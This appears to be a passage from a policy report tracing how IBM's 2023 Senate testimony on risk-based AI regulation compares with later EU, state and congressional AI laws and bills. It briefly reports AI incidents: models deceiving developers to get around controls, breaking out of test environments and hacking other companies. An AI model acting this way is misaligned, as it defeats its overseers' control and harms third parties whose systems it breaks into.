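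Some later work proposes regulating the company instead. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed applying the rules to large developers based on features of the business, such as its spending on AI research and development. They doubted that the computing power used in training would remain a good guide to what a model can do. They also pointed out that some risks come from how a company works, including what it does with models it has not released.

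### What legislators enacted

**European Union.** Montgomery told Coons that the conception of the EU's AI Act was "very consistent" with precision regulation. This fairly described the European Commission's original 2021 proposal, which sorted AI mainly by use. But on 11 May 2023, five days before the hearing, two committees of the European Parliament had approved amendments aimed at general-purpose models. The amendments would require developers to assess and reduce risks and register their models. Developers of generative models would also have to publish summaries of the copyrighted material used in training. Montgomery did not mention these amendments. In December, Barrett and colleagues warned that several EU countries were trying to weaken or remove the provisions on general-purpose models.

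The final Act, adopted in 2024, regulates both uses and models. Assessing a person's creditworthiness is a high-risk use, and a company that puts a general-purpose system to such a use can take on its provider's legal duties. Developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on their models and publish a summary of the training content. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations poses systemic risk, and its developer must also test it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The rules on models began to apply in August 2025, earlier than the main rules on high-risk uses. Montgomery's comparison therefore fits only part of the Act, although she requested something close to the summary of training content.

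Colorado passed a law on high-risk uses of AI in 2024, then repealed and replaced it on 14 May 2026 (LawFuel, *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act*, 2026). Zweifel-Keegan explained in *A view from DC* (2026) that the original never took effect and that its narrower replacement, SB 26-189, applies from 1 January 2027. PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) described the change as a shift from the technology itself towards real-world outcomes, which is almost Montgomery's formula.

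A Taiwanese news report, *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任* (葉, 2026), gives the fullest account of the duties under Colorado's new AI law. The law covers automated systems that materially influence decisions on matters such as jobs, housing, loans, insurance and health care. Developers must tell deployers about a system's intended uses, known limits and categories of training data. Deployers must notify people beforehand and, if a decision goes against someone, explain it within 30 days and offer a way to request human review. 葉 does not list impact assessments, which the 2024 law required, among the duties. The attorney general enforces the law, and individuals have no private right of action.

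The bank's chatbot would fall under this law when it helps with a loan, if its advice has more than a trivial effect on the outcome. How large an effect is enough was still in dispute in autumn 2026. The developer shares liability for discrimination only if the bank used the system as intended, so a developer that never intended its general-purpose model for lending might not be liable.

The timetable has also drawn objections. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce for at least twelve months between the final rules and the start of the duties. The October draft kept the January date. In April, Elon Musk's company xAI had sued over the 2024 law, and Mills (2026) reported in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that enforcement was on hold.

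California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, regulates the developers of the most powerful models, whatever people use those models for. Its author, Senator Scott Wiener, presented it in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* as a transparency requirement for the largest AI companies. Developers must publish safety frameworks, report critical incidents and respect protections for whistleblowers. But Moses (2026) pointed out in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that no California law sets a safety standard that a model must meet before release. A later law, SB 813, creates government-approved auditors but doesn't require anyone to hire them.

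The reporting duty has already failed to cover a serious case. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that SB 53 did not cover a hacking incident involving OpenAI, an omission that Wiener called a mistake. At the start of December 2026, the state's attorney general and a state senator proposed a bill with "speed limits" on AI development (*California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails*, CBS News, 2026).

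New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets thresholds for both models and companies. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) explained that the act covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, ten times the EU's figure, and puts extra duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must register with the state and publish a safety framework. All developers of covered models must publish transparency reports and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, but the public cannot obtain the incident reports under the state's public records law.

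Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). In November the attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law (EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026)). StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) reported that a proposed second version would require independent audits and might limit the computing power companies use.

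RAISE addresses "catastrophic risk", meaning the risk of a single incident that causes more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. An invented polling place falls far below that threshold, and Colorado's law does not include voting among the decisions it covers.

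## How the press and Washington responded

Altman drew most of the attention on 16 May. He had never testified before Congress, and about 60 lawmakers had dined with him the night before. Axios, which reported the dinner, sorted the hearing into six themes, naming Altman under five and Montgomery under one. Fox News (2023) named her once, in a story mostly about Marcus's warnings, and linked to three other stories with Altman in the headline.

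### How outlets described Montgomery's position

Some outlets stressed that the witnesses agreed AI needed rules. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, IBM Ask Senate to Act on AI After Past Tech Failures* (2023) opens with OpenAI and IBM calling on senators to "more heavily regulate artificial intelligence technologies". Montgomery wanted new legal duties for companies, but very few for low-risk uses.

The Decoder's *An unlikely alliance* reported that all three witnesses had called for licences for models above a certain level of risk. That overstates Montgomery's position, since she told Graham only that some AI tools might "potentially" need a licence. The Decoder correctly reported that she preferred existing agencies to a new one. The law firm Akin Gump (2023) similarly blurred her position in a memo of the same day, which said that the witnesses had advocated licensing and transparency requirements.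 *Oversight of AI*, a summary by the law firm Gibson Dunn, was more careful. It said that senators and witnesses generally agreed that AI needed regulation, but not on the approach or the extent.

The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, published the fullest account of precision regulation. It covered all four elements of the proposal, IBM's ethics board and Montgomery's doubts about a pause, and it disclosed that she sat on one of the association's advisory boards. But its passage on who should regulate AI quoted Marcus on a Cabinet-level organisation and left out Montgomery's answers to Graham, so readers did not learn that she disagreed with the other witnesses about a new agency.

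Axios and Fox News did report that disagreement. Fox News mentioned only the split over an agency, not licences. Axios gave the most accurate short account of what Montgomery told Graham, reporting that she opposed a new agency and thought licences should "potentially" be required for some types of AI.

Axios, Fox News, the IAPP and The Decoder omitted her later exchange with Booker, in which she was more open to an agency. Anyone who relied on Axios would have thought she opposed an agency more firmly than she did. The exchange was easy to check, because Hendrix (2023) published a rush transcript of the hearing, *Transcript*, the same day.

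### What policy groups wanted

The policy groups that commented that week mostly ignored IBM's proposal, even when they wanted something similar. Paul Lekas, who led public policy at the Software & Information Industry Association, responded to the hearing without mentioning IBM. He wanted Congress to take existing laws into account, aim any new safeguards at the highest-risk applications and give agencies enough resources to oversee them. Montgomery had told Coons much the same. Lekas also worried that hype about generative AI would distract Congress from other issues. His association represents software companies, many of which would benefit if Congress left lower-risk products alone.

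Chamber of Progress (2023), a technology industry group, sent the subcommittee a letter dated the day of the hearing. IBM appears only in a footnote about fraud detection. K.J. Bagchi, who signed the letter, asked for a national privacy law and for rules requiring companies to assess the risks of their algorithms and reduce bias. His example was software that predicts reoffending, which had led judges to grant bail less often to Black defendants than to similar white ones.

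Bagchi's industry group also asked Congress for safe harbors and "rights to cure", which usually let a company fix a violation before it faces a penalty. He argued that these protections would encourage developers to look for bias in their own systems. IBM had made a similar case for safe harbors in 2020, but Montgomery did not repeat it.

Only Brookings, a Washington think tank, discussed Montgomery's proposal directly. The day after the hearing, its *Senate hearing highlights AI harms and need for tougher regulation* (2023) endorsed her view that high-risk uses need closer scrutiny. It also favoured a new agency, without mentioning that she had argued against one. It warned that without such an agency, finance, health, housing and other fields would each get their own AI rules, creating a disjointed and ineffective "Tower of Babel".

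That is a difficulty for IBM's plan, though perhaps a smaller one than Brookings suggested. Montgomery wanted a common definition of high risk, which would give the separate regulators a shared starting point. Some differences between fields are also useful, since a test for bias in lending would do little to show whether a medical system is safe. A general-purpose model used in all these fields is a bigger problem, because several regulators might each examine one use of it while none examined the model itself.

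### The Blumenthal–Hawley framework

In September 2023 Blumenthal and Hawley circulated a framework for legislation that rejected most of Montgomery's advice on enforcement. The Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript of the subcommittee's 12 September hearing records Blumenthal's summary of the plan, which included a licensing regime for companies engaged in "high-risk AI development" and an independent oversight body that would work with other agencies. He also wanted federal enforcement and private rights of action, which Montgomery had opposed in her written answers three months earlier. Hawley, who had doubted in May that an agency would work, now backed a plan with an oversight body as well as the lawsuits he preferred.

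Blumenthal still used some of IBM's language, calling for "risk-based rules" and for transparency about the limits and uses of AI models. But he applied the term "high-risk" to development rather than to uses, as Montgomery had, so under his plan a company could need a licence before anyone had decided what its model was for.

He also answered colleagues who thought existing laws were enough. The country already regulated the safety of airlines and drugs, he said, but nobody would argue that cars and medical devices therefore needed no rules of their own. This only partly answered Montgomery, who agreed that AI needed new rules but wanted existing regulators to enforce them.

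Brad Smith of Microsoft and William Dally, chief scientist at the chipmaker Nvidia, testified that day. Smith praised the framework and asked for an independent agency, with licences for advanced models and for high-risk uses. Dally's position was closer to IBM's. He said that existing laws already governed many uses of AI, and that services in high-risk sectors could face stricter licensing "when necessary". Such a licence depends on the use rather than the model, so it may be what Montgomery had in mind when she told Graham that some tools might need one.

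Blumenthal hoped for legislation by the end of 2023, but Congress did not enact the framework. In 2025 he and Hawley introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, developers whose systems crossed a threshold of computing power would have to submit them to the Department of Energy for testing before release.

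Licensing remained possible under the 2025 bill. The bill would require a detailed plan for permanent federal oversight within 360 days, according to *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, an analysis by MIRI, a research institute that warns of catastrophe from superintelligent AI. The plan could include licensing, a new agency or both.

### Altman's reversal and IBM's position

On 8 May 2025 Altman testified to the Senate Commerce Committee and rejected much of what he had proposed two years earlier. In 2023 he had wanted the government to require models to pass safety tests before release. Lima-Strong (2025) reported in *Transcript* that he now said it would be "disastrous" to require developers to vet their systems before release. When senators asked whether the National Institute of Standards and Technology should set standards for AI, a milder idea, he said, "I don't think we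 need it. It can be helpful." Smith, who had asked the Senate to require licences in September 2023, joined him in urging a hands-off approach.

In *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could ‘slow down’ U.S*, Goldman (2025) noted that the 2025 hearing was about competition with China, whereas senators in 2023 had mainly wanted to discuss safety. This could explain why Altman said little about safety, but not why he opposed vetting, which had been central to his earlier proposal. Goldman also pointed to changes at OpenAI. By the summer of 2024, half of the staff who had worked on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left, and by the time of the hearing nearly a fifth of the company worked in sales. These figures suggest a commercial motive but do not prove one.

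In May 2025, then, Altman was asking for less regulation than Montgomery had in 2023, when she wanted mandatory impact assessments for high-risk uses.

IBM's position moved less. In interviews in 2025 and 2026, Krishna still wanted one national law and still relied on existing regulators, but he also accepted government security reviews of models, provided they were quick. That is a notable concession, because a security review examines the technology itself, whatever its use. His condition is consistent with his 2023 complaint that licensing would slow innovation.

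By then the federal government was already influencing when companies released their models. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, wrote that OpenAI launched new models in 2026 with a preview for a small group of partners, at the government's request. Altman called this "bad news". On 8 July Axios reported that the Trump administration had cleared one of them, GPT-5.6, for a broad launch. The think tank concluded that government approval before release had become an established practice. This practice resembled the approval Altman had proposed in 2023, but no law defined it, and he had since turned against the idea.

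### The bills before Congress in December 2026

In June 2026, Representatives Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, produced draft legislation that would have given IBM part of what it wanted. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that, under the draft, federal law would displace state laws on AI development for three years.

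Trahan and Obernolte introduced a revised version in July as the FRONTIER Act. According to a summary by the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026), a new under secretary of commerce would set minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks and receive reports of serious incidents, such as a model deceiving its developer to get around controls. The under secretary would also license independent verification organisations to assess developers. Because the government would license these organisations rather than the models, the bill avoids much of Krishna's objection that licensing would favour the companies already in the lead.

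By July the sponsors had also narrowed preemption to the catastrophic risks the bill covered. States could still legislate on child safety, privacy and consumer protection. Rep. Trahan's office said this had resolved the main concern of Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, which now supported the bill.

In September Public Knowledge and other groups urged the Senate to adopt binding government safety standards and mandatory independent audits, in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). They also wanted states to remain free to go further than Congress. They cited accounts from several whistleblowers and that summer's incidents involving AI systems. Montgomery's impact assessments would not satisfy the groups, because companies would carry out the assessments themselves.

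By early December Congress had three major proposals. Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act again, this time without Obernolte as a formal sponsor. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act, which Targeted News Service carried on 2 December. The next day Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, announced the MONITOR Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared the three. The table sets its findings beside Montgomery's requests.

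| | Montgomery, 2023 | FRONTIER Act, revised | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act, draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Existing agencies first; open to a new one | New regulator in the Commerce Department | New regulator in the Commerce Department | New regulator in the Commerce Department |
| Release of models | No general approval; some tools might "potentially" need a licence | Government can block dangerous models; no binding federal safety standards | Developers need approval before release | Models must meet government standards; the commerce secretary can block release |
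| Who tests | The companies | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| State laws | Federal law should displace those on similar concerns | Stronger state laws stand | Stronger state laws stand | Stronger state laws stand |

All three bills deal with the most advanced models, so they mostly address different dangers from the ones Montgomery emphasised, such as unfair decisions on credit or jobs. Congress could pass any of them and still adopt precision regulation for AI used in those decisions. The new regulator might even be consistent with her answer to Booker, though she wanted any such body to oversee how AI is used.

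The MONITOR Act conflicts most clearly with IBM's position on licensing. Krishna might accept the review it requires if the regulator worked quickly, but a developer would still need permission to release its model. The SAFE AI Act would go further in other ways. Government evaluators would test models even before a company used them internally. Montgomery's rules would barely reach that stage because they apply mostly to systems in use with customers or the public.

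The SAFE AI Act would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, limit how fast a company's models gain new abilities. The center could require human oversight of AI development too, which Hashim and colleagues think would let it ban fully automated AI research. At the 2023 hearing, Montgomery doubted that even a six-month pause was practical.

The SAFE AI Act would hold developers liable when their models take unintended actions that affect third parties, such as breaking into another company's computers while carrying out a harmless task. Montgomery had written that AI needed no new liability framework, but Krishna later said that developers should answer for flaws in their systems. An unintended break-in looks very much like a flaw, so the bill is easier to reconcile with his statement than with hers.

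IBM has fared worst on preemption, since none of the three bills would override stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues called this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". Some of the support for state powers comes from Republicans. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), published by Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' office, Maloy, a Utah Republican, said the SAFE AI Act would let her state and others set their own safeguards.

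In the same announcement, Beyer explained the bill's urgency by citing recent AI incidents and warnings from experts, and Jacobs said companies' models were breaking out of test environments and hacking other companies. None of the three sponsors mentioned the 2023 hearing.

The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three proposals with formal support from both parties, and Maloy is its only Republican sponsor. If Congress passed it, the commerce secretary could almost immediately issue emergency orders to halt dangerous models, but most of its other rules would not take effect for 18 months.
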